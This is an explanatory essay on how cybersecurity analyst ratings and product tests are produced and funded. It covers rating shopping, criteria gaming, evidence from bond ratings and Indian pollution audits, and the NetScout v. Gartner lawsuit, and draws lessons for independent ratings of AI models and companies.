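# Analyst ratings in cybersecurity and what they teach about independent AI safety ratings

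## Who rates security products, and who pays

Cybersecurity ratings are published judgements of the software that organisations buy to protect their computers, and of the companies that sell it. In an analyst rating, a research firm's analysts rank vendors using their own judgement. The best-known example is the Magic Quadrant, a chart from the research and advisory company Gartner. In a product test, a laboratory exposes a security product to real or simulated attacks and records how it responds. Buyers use both to decide what to purchase, and vendors quote good results in their advertising. In either case, the organisation that issues the rating (the rater) may also earn money from the company whose product it judges (the rated party).

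AI companies and models now receive ratings too. Readers of those ratings are in much the same position as buyers of security software, because they cannot easily check the quality themselves and the rater often depends on the company it rates for access, information or income. Security ratings are much older, so researchers, courts and customers have had time to learn what happens to ratings when the rated companies have strong reasons to influence them.

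### Why buyers cannot easily judge for themselves

Most business software shows its faults in use. If an accounting program adds up wrongly, the staff notice within days. But security software is mainly meant to deal with rare events, so a buyer can own a poor product for years without finding out.

Suppose a company faces one serious attack a year, and that a good product stops 95% of such attacks while a mediocre one stops 80%. After five years, the company has a 77% chance of a clean record with the good product (0.95⁵) and a 33% chance with the mediocre one, so a clean record is weak evidence of quality. The evidence is even weaker in practice, because companies don't notice every failure. An intruder whom the software misses sets off no alarm and may stay in the network for months. Companies that do discover a breach seldom announce which product failed, so other buyers learn little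 from it.

To test security products properly, a buyer's staff must install each one on a realistic set of machines, adjust it, and then attack those machines with the skill of a real intruder. Few organisations employ people who can do this, and fewer can afford to do it for ten competing products. Security software comes close to being what economists call a "credence good", something whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. The basic case for ratings is that a rater can examine the products once and spread the cost over thousands of readers.

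### How Gartner makes a Magic Quadrant

Most of what is public about the method comes from Gartner itself. Gartner starts by choosing a market. According to its *FAQ*, it picks markets that are established and distinct, and where comparing vendors would be useful to its clients. Very new or very mature markets may get a Market Guide, a different kind of report.

The analysts then set inclusion criteria, the conditions a vendor must meet to be rated. According to Everything-PR, a public-relations trade site, these usually include a revenue threshold, a customer count and a set of product features. Gartner also considers customer interest, which it gauges partly from its clients' questions and partly from what it calls "vendor engagement". Vendors that don't meet the criteria may be mentioned in the text but don't appear on the chart. Gartner cautions that exclusion does not make a vendor a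 bad choice. But a revenue threshold excludes small companies before anyone has assessed how well their products work, which is relevant to whether rankings favour large vendors.

Vendors can neither opt in to Gartner's ratings nor withdraw from them. Gartner's ombuds office, which handles complaints about its research, told vendors who had announced their "withdrawal" that analysts include every vendor that meets the criteria, whether or not it cooperates (Gartner, 2025). This rule prevents one form of manipulation, in which a vendor withdraws to avoid a poor rating. Gartner also promises to send the market definition and inclusion criteria to all vendors under consideration at the same time, with no early notice for clients.

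The analysts then collect evidence. Vendors fill in a detailed questionnaire and present their products in a briefing. Briefings also take place outside the rating season, and Gartner opens them to clients and non-clients, though it decides whether a vendor's size and scope suit its research. Gartner's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results* (2026) reports more than 23,000 vendor briefings a year, alongside over 510,000 interactions with clients. Many vendors have an analyst relations team to inform and persuade the analysts who rate them. Spotlight, a consultancy that serves such teams, advises them to set up a task force from several departments, keep a central store of evidence arranged around Gartner's criteria, and finish each step two weeks before Gartner's deadline.

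Rockhold's *Gartner's Magic Quadrant Evolution Demands Consistent, Orchestrated Influence* describes a questionnaire with significantly fewer questions and more reuse of answers that a vendor has already given for an overlapping market. These changes reduce the work for small vendors, which have fewer people to fill in forms.

Gartner's analysts learn what customers think partly by interviewing customers whom vendors name, and a vendor is unlikely to name an unhappy one. They also talk to Gartner clients who are choosing software, and users post reviews on Gartner's Peer Insights website. Vendors have less control over who contributes to these sources, although they can still encourage satisfied customers to post reviews.

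The analysts then score each vendor on 15 weighted criteria, grouped under two axes. Gartner lists seven under "Ability to Execute":

- products and services
- overall viability
- sales execution and pricing
- market responsiveness
- marketing execution
- customer experience
- operations

The other eight make up "Completeness of Vision":

- market understanding
- marketing strategy
- sales strategy
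- product strategy
- business model
- industry strategy
- innovation
- geographic strategy

A weight sets how much a criterion counts towards a vendor's position on the axis. A vendor with excellent software but clumsy marketing would place lower if the analysts shifted weight from products to marketing. Clients who disagree with the weights can change them in an interactive version of Gartner's chart, which then updates the vendors' positions.

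Few of the 15 criteria concern protection. Four are about sales and marketing, and none is a measured rate of attacks stopped. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe a vendor's standing in its market. Keith Andes, who once co-wrote a Magic Quadrant for Gartner and now works for a vendor that Gartner rates, writes in *Most Software Buyers Misuse the Gartner Magic Quadrant* that the Magic Quadrant is "not even a product evaluation". Gartner sells a companion report, Critical Capabilities, in which analysts compare the products themselves.

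The two axes divide the chart into four quadrants. Leaders score well on both axes. Challengers execute well but have a weaker plan for the future, while Visionaries have a strong plan but have not yet shown that they can deliver it. Niche Players score low on both axes. They may serve one part of the market very well or may be struggling, and readers cannot tell which from the position alone.

Other analysts review the draft before publication, and the result is meant to be a consensus rather than one person's opinion. Vendors can check the draft for factual errors. For its research in general, Gartner gives them between four hours and one week, depending on the document's length. A vendor that still objects can go to the ombuds office, which reports to Gartner's general counsel and not to the business units. The finished report carries an "as of" date, and the analysts don't consider anything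 that happened after it.

Gartner normally updates each Magic Quadrant once a year. Its chief executive, Gene Hall, told investors in February 2026 that the company had cut the average time needed to create reports such as Magic Quadrants by 75% compared with 2024 (S&P Global Market Intelligence, *Gartner, Inc. FQ4 2025 Earnings Call Transcripts*, 2026). More current charts are useful in a field that changes as quickly as security, but analysts also have less time to check what vendors send them unless all the time saved comes from editing and production.

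Gartner's output has grown as well. Mahon, Nigam and Dixit (2024), in *Invest Implications*, counted 71 Magic Quadrants covering 663 vendors in the year to early 2024. Two years later Woodyer (2026), in *Magic Quadrant Vendor Participation Report, 1Q26*, counted 124 covering 1,039 vendors. Both counts include every technology market that Gartner rates, not only security. The rise is probably smaller than it looks, because the starting year may have been a low one. The software vendor Sirion, in *How To Use Gartner® Magic Quadrant™ For Solution Selection*, reports over 100 markets and more than 1,000 vendors for 2022.

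Gartner advises clients to use the Magic Quadrant to narrow a list of candidates, and warns against relying on it alone (Flewelling, Weaver and Black, 2024, *How Markets and Vendors Are Evaluated in Gartner Magic Quadrants*). The shortlist still matters, because a vendor left off it has no chance to show the buyer its product.

### Other rankings, and tests in the laboratory

Two other research firms, Forrester and IDC, publish similar charts. In the Forrester Wave, analysts score vendors on their current product and their strategy, and Forrester gives its clients the score for each criterion, so they can see why one vendor beat another. Gartner shows each vendor's position on the chart and describes its strengths and weaknesses in words, but forbids its analysts to discuss specific scores with vendors. The IDC MarketScape plots present capabilities against future strategy and draws each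 vendor as a bubble whose size reflects its market share, so readers can see market share separately from merit.

Testing laboratories, unlike analyst firms, install competing products on identical machines and expose them to malicious files, malicious websites or a simulated intrusion that copies the methods of a known criminal group. For each attack, engineers record whether the product blocked it, only raised an alert, or missed it. They also run harmless programs, because a product that blocked everything would detect every attack but be useless. The results are closer to what a buyer wants to know than an analyst's opinion of a marketing strategy. But they apply only to the attacks and settings the engineers chose, and vendors can often decide whether to take part, as in the evaluations run by MITRE, an American non-profit.

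### Where the money comes from

Gartner's largest source of income is subscriptions, which give clients its research and time with its analysts. Its *2025 Annual Report* and its filing for the first half of 2026 divide revenue as follows.

| Segment | What Gartner sells | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insights | Subscriptions to research and advice | $5,073 million | $2,584 million |
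| Conferences | Attendance and exhibition space | $645 million | $322 million |
| Consulting | Custom studies and projects | $552 million | $261 million |
| Other | Mainly Digital Markets, a business that Gartner sold in February 2026 | $227 million | $19 million |
| Total | | $6,497 million | $3,187 million |

From April to June 2026, the most recent quarter in those filings, Insights brought in $1,290 million of Gartner's $1,676 million in revenue (Gartner, 2026).

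These segments do not separate technology buyers from vendors, both of which subscribe. In its *2024 Annual Report*, Gartner put technology vendors at "a little under one quarter" of its contract value, the annual value of its subscriptions. Contract value was then about $5.3 billion, so vendors of all kinds of technology were paying roughly $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion a year. That sum has probably grown, because vendor contract value rose by a mid-single-digit percentage in 2025.

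Gartner answers critics in *Independence and Objectivity* by saying that the "vast majority" of its revenue comes from users of technology. The subscription figures show a majority of roughly three quarters, which "vast" somewhat overstates, particularly as vendors also rent exhibition space at Gartner's conferences. Still, this mix gives Gartner a strong commercial incentive to protect its reputation among buyers, who would have little reason to renew if they thought vendors were buying their positions.

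Subscriptions give vendors both research and advice. Vendors can ask analysts questions and hire them for strategy sessions. Gartner forbids analysts to use these meetings to discuss research in progress or to coach a vendor on how to improve its position. It also bars analysts from owning shares in the firms they cover, and states that influence over its research "is not, and has never been, for sale". These rules prevent the crudest forms of corruption, but a client can still buy many more hours of conversation with analysts than a non-client gets. Finding out whether those hours change ratings requires evidence from outside Gartner.

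Raters earn a smaller income from reprints, which are copies of a rating report that vendors buy the right to distribute as marketing. Only vendors that are rated well have a reason to buy them, so this income depends on good ratings. But almost every chart pleases some vendor, so the rater can sell reprints without favouring any particular one. The number of people who read reprints came up in a lawsuit that the vendor NetScout brought against Gartner.

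Laboratories depend on vendors more directly than Gartner does. Some sell their reports to buyers, but many charge vendors a fee to enter a public test, commission a private one, or display a certification logo. Private tests allow rating shopping, in which a vendor obtains several results and publishes only the best. An arrangement in which the rater earns money from those it rates is called rated-party-pays. The term fully describes a laboratory whose income comes from test fees, and partly describes Gartner.

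### What could go wrong

Critics of these ratings often conflate complaints that need different evidence. The most familiar is pay-to-play, the charge that a rated party must buy the rater's services to be rated, or to be rated well. The strong version is that money buys a position, and a milder one is that paying clients learn what analysts care about and so present themselves better. Finding that clients get higher ratings than non-clients would not show that paying raised their ratings, since large and successful vendors can afford more advice and may also deserve better ratings. Testing the charge requires comparing clients with non-clients of similar quality, or comparing one vendor's ratings before and after it started paying.

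Criteria gaming, which is work that raises a score without a matching improvement in the quality it is meant to measure, can happen even when no money reaches the rater. A vendor might announce a feature in time for the questionnaire and leave it half-finished, or tune its product to recognise the attacks in a well-known test. Not all preparation is gaming, since a vendor that clearly documents a real feature helps analysts rate it accurately, but the two can look very similar from the outside.

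Ratings may increase market concentration, the degree to which a few companies hold most of a market's sales. Inclusion criteria keep small vendors off the chart, buyers draw their shortlists from the chart, and the vendors on it gain the revenue that qualifies them for next year's edition. This could happen even if analysts are honest and nobody games the ratings. But large vendors may also do well because they are better, or because buyers sensibly prefer a supplier that will survive, so a chart full of large vendors isn't enough to show that ratings increase concentration.

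Readers need a rating to be informative, meaning that they can learn from it how good or safe the rated thing is. A performative rating rewards the appearance of meeting its criteria, so readers learn little from it about quality. The difference is one of degree, and a rating can gradually shift from informative to performative. Suppose half the products in a market are good, and a top rating goes to 80% of the good products and 20% of the bad ones. A buyer who picks a top-rated product then has an 80% chance of getting a good one. If the makers of bad products learn what the rater looks for, and 80% of their products get the top rating too, the buyer's chance falls to 50%, the same as picking at random, even though the criteria and the good products' scores have not changed.

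A rating can also be informative about one quality and performative about another. A buyer may learn a good deal from a Magic Quadrant about which vendors will still be in business in five years, but much less about whose software would stop an intruder.

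## Models and experiments on who pays the rater

Rating shopping and criteria gaming both make a rating less informative, but they work differently, so a rule that stops one may not affect the other. Simple models show how much harm each can do even when the rater is honest. Whether payment makes raters less honest is a separate question. Much of the best evidence on it comes from outside technology: a field experiment with pollution auditors in India, studies of bond rating agencies, and a laboratory experiment on advice.

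### Publishing the best of several results

Suppose a test measures a product's true quality plus a random error, and the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. A vendor that takes the test once and publishes the result gets a score that is correct on average, but if it takes the test twice and publishes the better result, the score is too high on average by 0.56 standard deviations (the standard deviation is the typical size of the error). The better of two results equals their average plus half the gap between them. Errors in the average cancel out over many products, so the bias is half the expected gap, which is 1/√π, or 0.56, standard deviations.

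The advantage grows with the number of results, although the products in this example are all equally good.

| Results obtained | Expected best result (standard deviations above the truth) | Chance of beating an equally good product tested once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 67% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 91% |

The right-hand column follows from symmetry. If the shopper has five results and an equally good rival has one, each of the six is equally likely to be the highest, so the shopper has a five-in-six chance of having the highest result.

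Most of the gain comes from the first few results. A vendor with just three results would publish a score 0.85 too high on average, and going from five results to ten adds only 0.38. A cap on private tests would therefore have to be very low to help much.

Shopping distorts a ranking mainly because some vendors do more of it than others and buyers can't see how much. A large vendor may be able to pay for ten tests and a small one for only one. If every vendor instead took five tests and published its best, every score would be 1.16 too high, and a buyer who knew this could subtract it. The ranking would also be somewhat more reliable than one built on single tests, because the best of five results varies less than a single result. Buyers would do better still if vendors published all five results, because the average has no bias and less than half the error of a single test.

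The bias is proportional to the error. A vendor that takes a test ten times gains about 1.5 points if the test's typical error is one percentage point. That hardly matters if products differ by 20 points, but it can decide the order when the leaders are within a point of each other. An AI developer can gain a similar advantage by privately testing several versions of a model on the Arena leaderboard, a public ranking built from users' votes.

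### Preparing for the criteria

In a simple model of criteria gaming, a vendor's score has three parts:

score = quality + preparation + noise

Preparation here means only work that raises the score without improving the product. If the three parts of the score are independent, the variance of the scores across vendors (the square of their standard deviation) is the sum of the variances of the parts. If quality has a variance of 1, noise has 0.25 and preparation does not vary, the scores have a variance of 1.25, and quality explains 1/1.25, or 80%, of it. If the variance of preparation rises to 1, the total becomes 2.25 and quality explains only 44%. A buyer who sees a vendor score one point above average should expect its product to be 0.8 points better than average when preparation does not vary, and 0.44 points better when it does.

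Preparation makes the ranking less informative only when it differs between vendors. If every vendor hired the same consultant and gained the same ten points, the ranking would be as informative as before, but the vendors would have wasted their money and a reader might wrongly conclude that products had improved since last year.

Repeated testing helps against shopping when vendors must publish every result, but it does little here because the same preparation helps the vendor in every test. Averaging four tests cuts the variance of the noise to about 0.06, but raises quality's share of the variance in scores only from 44% to 48%.

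The estimate that quality accounts for 44% of the variation in scores rests on a strong assumption, that product quality and preparation are independent. The share rises to 69% if makers of better products also prepare more, with a correlation of 0.5, and falls to 20% if makers of worse products prepare more to compensate, with a correlation of −0.5. Readers can therefore learn little from the amount of preparation in an industry unless they know something about which makers are doing it.

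Something like criteria gaming appears in the market for bonds, which companies sell to borrow money. Rating agencies grade companies and their bonds by the risk that the borrower will not repay. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than similar companies, but did not default less often. The benefit was larger among companies with more reason to game the information they gave the agency or to pressure it. Investors seem to have noticed, since they paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings suggested.

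Mählmann did not assign relationships at random, so companies with long relationships may differ from others in some way he could not measure. But if they were simply safer, they should have defaulted less. The same check would work for security vendors with long-standing analyst relations teams, if anyone had good data on how often their products fail.

### Honest raters and trusting buyers

These models leave out the choices that raters and buyers make. Economists have included those choices in models of the bond market, where the companies that issue the bonds have long paid for most ratings.

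Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, assume that every agency truthfully reports what it finds. Published ratings are still biased when issuers shop for the best one, and the bias gets worse as assets become more complex, because honest agencies then disagree more and the issuer has a wider range of ratings to choose from. A security suite with dozens of settings, or an AI model whose score depends on the prompts and tools testers use, leaves more room for disagreement than a product with one obvious test.

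*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) adds agencies that may lie and investors who may believe them. In its model, an agency privately receives an imperfect signal of whether an investment is good or bad, then proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it decides to publish the rating. Some investors allow for these incentives, while others take ratings at face value. An agency loses reputation if it gives a good rating to an investment that later fails, so it inflates a rating when the fee outweighs the expected loss of reputation.

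A second rater can leave some buyers worse off. Suppose again that half of all products are good, and that each of two honest raters judges any product correctly 80% of the time.

- With one rater, a product with a good rating has an 80% chance of being good.
- With two raters, a buyer who sees two good ratings can be 94% confident.
- If vendors hide bad ratings, 96% of good products and 36% of bad ones can show at least one good rating. A trusting buyer who picks any of these products has only a 73% chance of getting a good one.

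A more careful buyer would notice that the vendor published only one of two ratings, infer that the other was bad, and put the chance at 50%. To do this, the buyer has to know that the vendor asked for two ratings.

Bolton and colleagues find that, for a wide range of assumptions, the market works better with one agency than with two, even though a second agency could provide more information. Ratings inflation is worst in booms, when more investors are trusting and fewer failures occur to expose a bad rating. It is also worse for issuers that bring an agency a lot of business. In cybersecurity, so few failures come to light at any time that a rater can overrate a product with little risk of exposure, as a credit rating agency can in a boom.

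Bolton and colleagues also draw remedies from the model. In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three main agencies that issuers would pay upfront, regardless of the rating. In the model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still shop for them, so Bolton and colleagues would also require publication of every rating an issuer requests. Even then, an issuer that can guess which agency will be generous need not approach the others. Upfront fees also give an agency less reason to invest in accuracy, because it earns the same fee for careless work. The economists therefore recommend oversight of the agency's methods.

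A testing laboratory that charges its entry fee in advance and publishes every result would meet both conditions. One that sells private tests and lets the vendor decide which results to release would not meet the second.

### Changing who hires and pays the auditor

The clearest evidence that how a rater is paid changes what it reports comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to commission a yearly audit from a certified outside auditor, which sends its readings to the state's pollution regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for a random half of the 473 eligible plants in two regions.

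The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each treated plant and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit from a central pool. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

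At plants under the old system, auditors reported that 93% complied with the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant. When engineers took their own readings, 59% were over the limit. The auditors had put 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. Some auditors probably also skipped readings, because plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant.

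The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were also more willing to report violations at the treated plants. This makes it unlikely that the experiment had merely attracted more honest firms.

Six months after the last audits, treated plants also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Part of the effect comes from a few extremely high readings at untreated plants. When Duflo and colleagues cap these readings, the effect falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they give reasons to think the readings were genuine.

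Gujarat already had the kind of rules that raters often cite to defend themselves. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. These rules did not stop widespread false reporting in a system where almost nobody checked the auditors' work.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that accuracy pay had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomise when it started. They also argue that the parts depend on one another, because a central pool would achieve little if plants could still pick a lenient auditor, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover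 the work. Proposals to pay AI raters from a common fund would copy only one part of this package.

The result applies best to ratings that someone else can check by measurement. A second laboratory can repeat a malware test, and a second team can rerun an evaluation of an AI model if it gets the same access. Nobody can remeasure a vendor's "market understanding", so a check on a Magic Quadrant could at most establish whether the vendor's factual claims were true. The raters are also paid differently. A Gujarat auditor depended on the plant for its fee and could lose the job to a more lenient competitor. Gartner depends mainly on technology users for its income, and a vendor cannot hire another firm to write the Magic Quadrant. A laboratory that depends on test fees is in a position much closer to the auditors'.

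### Charging the company that issues the bond

Bond rating agencies, like analyst firms, publish opinions about things that nobody can yet measure. They originally sold these opinions to investors, but the main agencies began charging issuers in the early 1970s. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites an observation that the change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which made it harder to stop buyers from sharing reports with people who had not paid.

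The two largest rating agencies began charging issuers at different times, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974, which created a natural experiment. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. Since Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in borrowers' finances cannot explain the change.

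The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the rise lowered the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Ratings rose only for bonds that posed a greater conflict of interest, either because they were likely to bring S&P higher fees or because the issuer had more to gain from a better rating.

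Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same switches but finds that, after the agencies started charging issuers, they became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to agencies that charged investors. Their more optimistic ratings also went to companies that later earned higher profits. The proposed explanation is that a paying issuer shares more private information with the agency, which can then recognise strengths that outsiders miss.

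The two studies differ more on what the increase means than on whether it happened. Better information alone can't easily explain Jiang and colleagues' finding that only bonds with larger conflicts benefited. But they compared ratings with another agency's opinion, and outcomes such as defaults and profits are a better test of whether ratings are informative. Payment could have led to both some leniency and better information.

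Security vendors could make the same argument for the hours they spend with analysts. But Gartner also takes briefings from vendors that are not clients, which weakens the argument because vendors can tell an analyst something useful without paying. In AI, developers control access to unreleased models and internal records, so a rater that works closely with a developer may learn things that an outsider cannot. Its ratings would still have to be compared with what the models later do to test whether this access makes them more accurate.

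Charging the reader doesn't remove every conflict either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a smaller agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that paid higher interest. Regulations make some investors hold extra capital against poorly rated bonds, so those investors gain when a risky, high-paying bond gets a good rating. A security manager who has already bought a product may likewise be glad to see it rated as a Leader, whoever paid for the research. In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) accepts that shopping has inflated ratings but argues that ending issuers' payments would not by itself make ratings more accurate. Like Bolton and colleagues, who worried about upfront fees, he distinguishes the incentive to flatter from the incentive to do careful work.

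### Adding a rival rater

Regulators have often hoped that more competition would improve bond ratings. The economists Becker and Milbourn tested this using the growth of Fitch from a minor agency into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others, so they could test whether Moody's and S&P behaved differently where Fitch became stronger.

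Using data from 1995 to 2006, they found that the older agencies' ratings were higher where Fitch had a larger share. When that share was 14 percentage points higher, about one company in five was rated one notch higher (A instead of A−, for example). When they compared each company only with itself over time and allowed for changes in its finances, the estimate fell to one in nine, and the statistical evidence was weaker.

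The ratings also became less useful for predicting default. In one version of the analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies with low, "speculative" ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with better, "investment grade" ratings, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was high. Accounting figures predicted default equally well in both cases, so the decline did not occur because Fitch had grown where defaults were harder to predict.

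Becker and Milbourn doubt that shopping was the cause, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all public corporate bonds in the United States whether or not the issuer pays. They think reputation is the more likely explanation. An honest agency gives up some business now to keep the trust that will bring business later, and a strong rival reduces how much later business the agency can expect from staying honest. If they are right, Gartner's refusal to let vendors withdraw would prevent one kind of selection but not remove the commercial pressure to be generous.

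Later research has made this result less certain. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the effect of Fitch's market share and found no relation with ratings once they accounted for unobserved differences between industries. These differences are a serious concern because Fitch chose where to expand. Becker and Milbourn had tried to address this by predicting Fitch's later growth from its 1995 market shares alone, but this method fails if those early shares were connected to something else that later changed ratings.

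The timing is also evidence against simple rating inflation. *Structural Shifts in Credit Rating Standards* reports that investment-grade standards tightened by 1.3 notches between 2002 and 2007, while Fitch was gaining ground. This finding and Becker and Milbourn's can both be true, because their method removes changes common to all industries. Standards could have tightened everywhere, but less where Fitch was strong. Still, the tightening means that competition was not the main influence on the overall level of ratings in those years.

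Studies of other markets have produced mixed results:

- In Japan, S&P's ratings rose relative to those in other countries after a local competitor gained official recognition from US regulators, according to HKUST's *Market Power and Credit Ratings Globally and Japan* (2023). This supports Becker and Milbourn.
- For government debt, Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym (2021), in *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after another agency, DBRS, did so.
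- For insurance companies, a study that Becker and Milbourn cite found that ratings became more informative when S&P entered a market previously served by one agency.

There is more direct evidence that raters earn more by being lenient. *Do Rating Agencies Benefit* studies a recalibration that gave clients of Moody's and Fitch better ratings on municipal bonds, which local governments sell to borrow money. Both agencies then collected larger fees and gained market share. Even an honest rater can notice this result, and a competitor that keeps stricter standards has to accept losing customers.

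Competition among Gartner, Forrester and IDC differs usefully from this because a vendor cannot hide an unfavourable chart from the research firm's subscribers. But the vendor can buy reprints of a favourable chart and not mention the others. A buyer who relies on vendors' advertisements therefore faces much the same problem as Bolton and colleagues' trusting investor, while a subscriber to all three firms benefits from their different opinions. AI companies have even more choice, since they can choose which of many benchmark results to feature in an announcement.

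### Telling buyers about the conflict

Disclosing payments is easier than changing who pays. If a report stated how much the rated party had paid, readers could in principle discount the rating accordingly. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this idea with students who guessed the value of coins in a jar. These students saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. Each received advice from another student who could examine the jar more closely.

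Advisers who earned more when the estimator was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers who earned more when the estimator guessed high suggested about $20 when the estimator didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 when the estimator did. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice more, but the extra discount was less than $3, which didn't offset the roughly $4 that disclosure had led advisers to add. Their guesses were therefore further from those of estimators with unconflicted advisers, and they earned less than estimators who weren't told.

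Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount what they hear, and that they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. Both explanations could apply to a professional rater, but probably less strongly, since the student advisers had no reputation to protect and no editor checking their advice. The estimators' difficulty is more likely to apply to ratings. A buyer who knows how much of Gartner's income comes from vendors still can't tell whether to move a particular vendor's dot on the chart, or how far.

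## What lawsuits over ratings revealed

Outsiders seldom see the emails and drafts behind a rating. Some of Gartner's became public because NetScout, which makes network monitoring products, sued over a 2014 Magic Quadrant that placed it among the Challengers instead of the Leaders. NetScout accused Gartner of pay-to-play and lost, but the Connecticut Supreme Court's opinion in *NetScout Systems, Inc. v. Gartner, Inc.*, released in January 2020, describes in detail how the analysts arrived at that placement. Two lawsuits between security vendors and a testing laboratory provide similar evidence about product tests.

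Gartner won on summary judgment, which a judge can grant without a trial if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. In deciding this, the judge must interpret the evidence in the way most favourable to the side that would lose its chance at a trial, in this case NetScout. So although the emails are real, the court's account of events is the version most helpful to NetScout, and no jury weighed it against Gartner's.

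### Analysts who also sold advice

Gartner sold vendors consulting under the name Strategic Advisory Services. The analysts who marketed and delivered it were also on the team that placed vendors on the chart. Gartner judged analysts partly by the revenue they generated, including consulting sales. The court gave no figure for how much weight revenue carried, so the strength of the incentive is unclear from its account.

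NetScout bought none of this consulting, which bothered Jonah Kowall, the research vice president who later circulated drafts of the chart. In January 2013 he wrote to Julie Dempster, Gartner's account executive for NetScout, that he did not understand why the company didn't attend shows or buy advisory services. He called its analyst relations and marketing potentially the worst of any vendor he dealt with. In April he complained that NetScout did not work with Gartner the way its competitors did. Dempster told him in July that an advisory day was "so key for us to gain exposure and further licensing and engagements" at NetScout. Three weeks later, Gartner announced a new Magic Quadrant for NetScout's market.

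Kowall's emails show that he helped to rate NetScout, knew it wasn't buying from Gartner, and discussed this with the person responsible for selling to it. He also complained that NetScout was hard to reach, which an analyst could do without wanting its money. Gartner's rule against coaching vendors in paid meetings would not cover these exchanges, because they were between its own employees.

### Three days in December

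NetScout lost its place among the Leaders within a few days.

| Date in 2013 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 December | Kowall sends colleagues a draft chart with NetScout among the Leaders. |
| 3 December | NetScout tells Dempster that it will not take part in the advisory day. |
| 4 December | A new draft puts NetScout on the line between Leaders and Challengers. Kowall writes that NetScout and another vendor "should technically be leaders here, or at least on the line". |
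| 5 December | Kowall circulates a third draft, having "tweaked some of the weightings to give us better control". NetScout rises on Ability to Execute but falls on Completeness of Vision, which puts it deeper among the Challengers. |

NetScout's refusal came between the first draft and the second, which looks damaging. But NetScout sent the refusal to Dempster, and nothing in the court's account shows that Kowall had heard of it by the next day. On 4 December he was also arguing that NetScout deserved a better position, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to punish it. Almost all vendors' positions worsened as the analysts adjusted the chart, while NetScout's position relative to the others stayed fairly constant. The court found no message connecting the changes to vendors' spending.

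The emails do show a weakness in the method unrelated to money. Suppose one vendor scores 5 for innovation and 2 for marketing strategy, and a second scores 3 and 4. If innovation counts for 60% and marketing strategy for 40%, the first vendor wins by 3.8 to 3.4. If the analysts swap the weights, the second wins by 3.6 to 3.2, even though the scores for innovation and marketing strategy are the same. Analysts who adjust weights after seeing where the vendors land can therefore determine the outcome, even unintentionally. Kowall may have wanted "better control" for a good reason, such as correcting an implausible chart, but a reader of the finished report could not have known that he had adjusted the weights.

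Gartner has pointed to peer review as a safeguard, including in its statement on its 2017 trial court win. Several internal reviewers questioned why NetScout was a Challenger, so the review was more than a formality, but the placement did not change.

NetScout saw the draft in January 2014 and sent a detailed argument that Gartner had underrated its vision. Kowall asked NetScout to propose specific changes to the text before a final call. NetScout proposed none, and the call never took place. NetScout's chief executive, Anil Singhal, then told Gartner's ombuds office that he wanted the company to be named the leading vendor or removed from the report. Gartner did neither, and published the report on 6 March. It described Challengers as former leaders that were "struggling to deal with new technical demands and rising expectations", and cautioned that NetScout sold only hardware-based products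 when demand for software was growing.

### Who read the report

The case also produced rare figures on how a Magic Quadrant reaches its readers. Gartner made the report available to 40,000 subscribers, and more than 4,000 of them opened it. Vendors bought online reprints, which were viewed about 18,700 times, and 2,000 paper copies.

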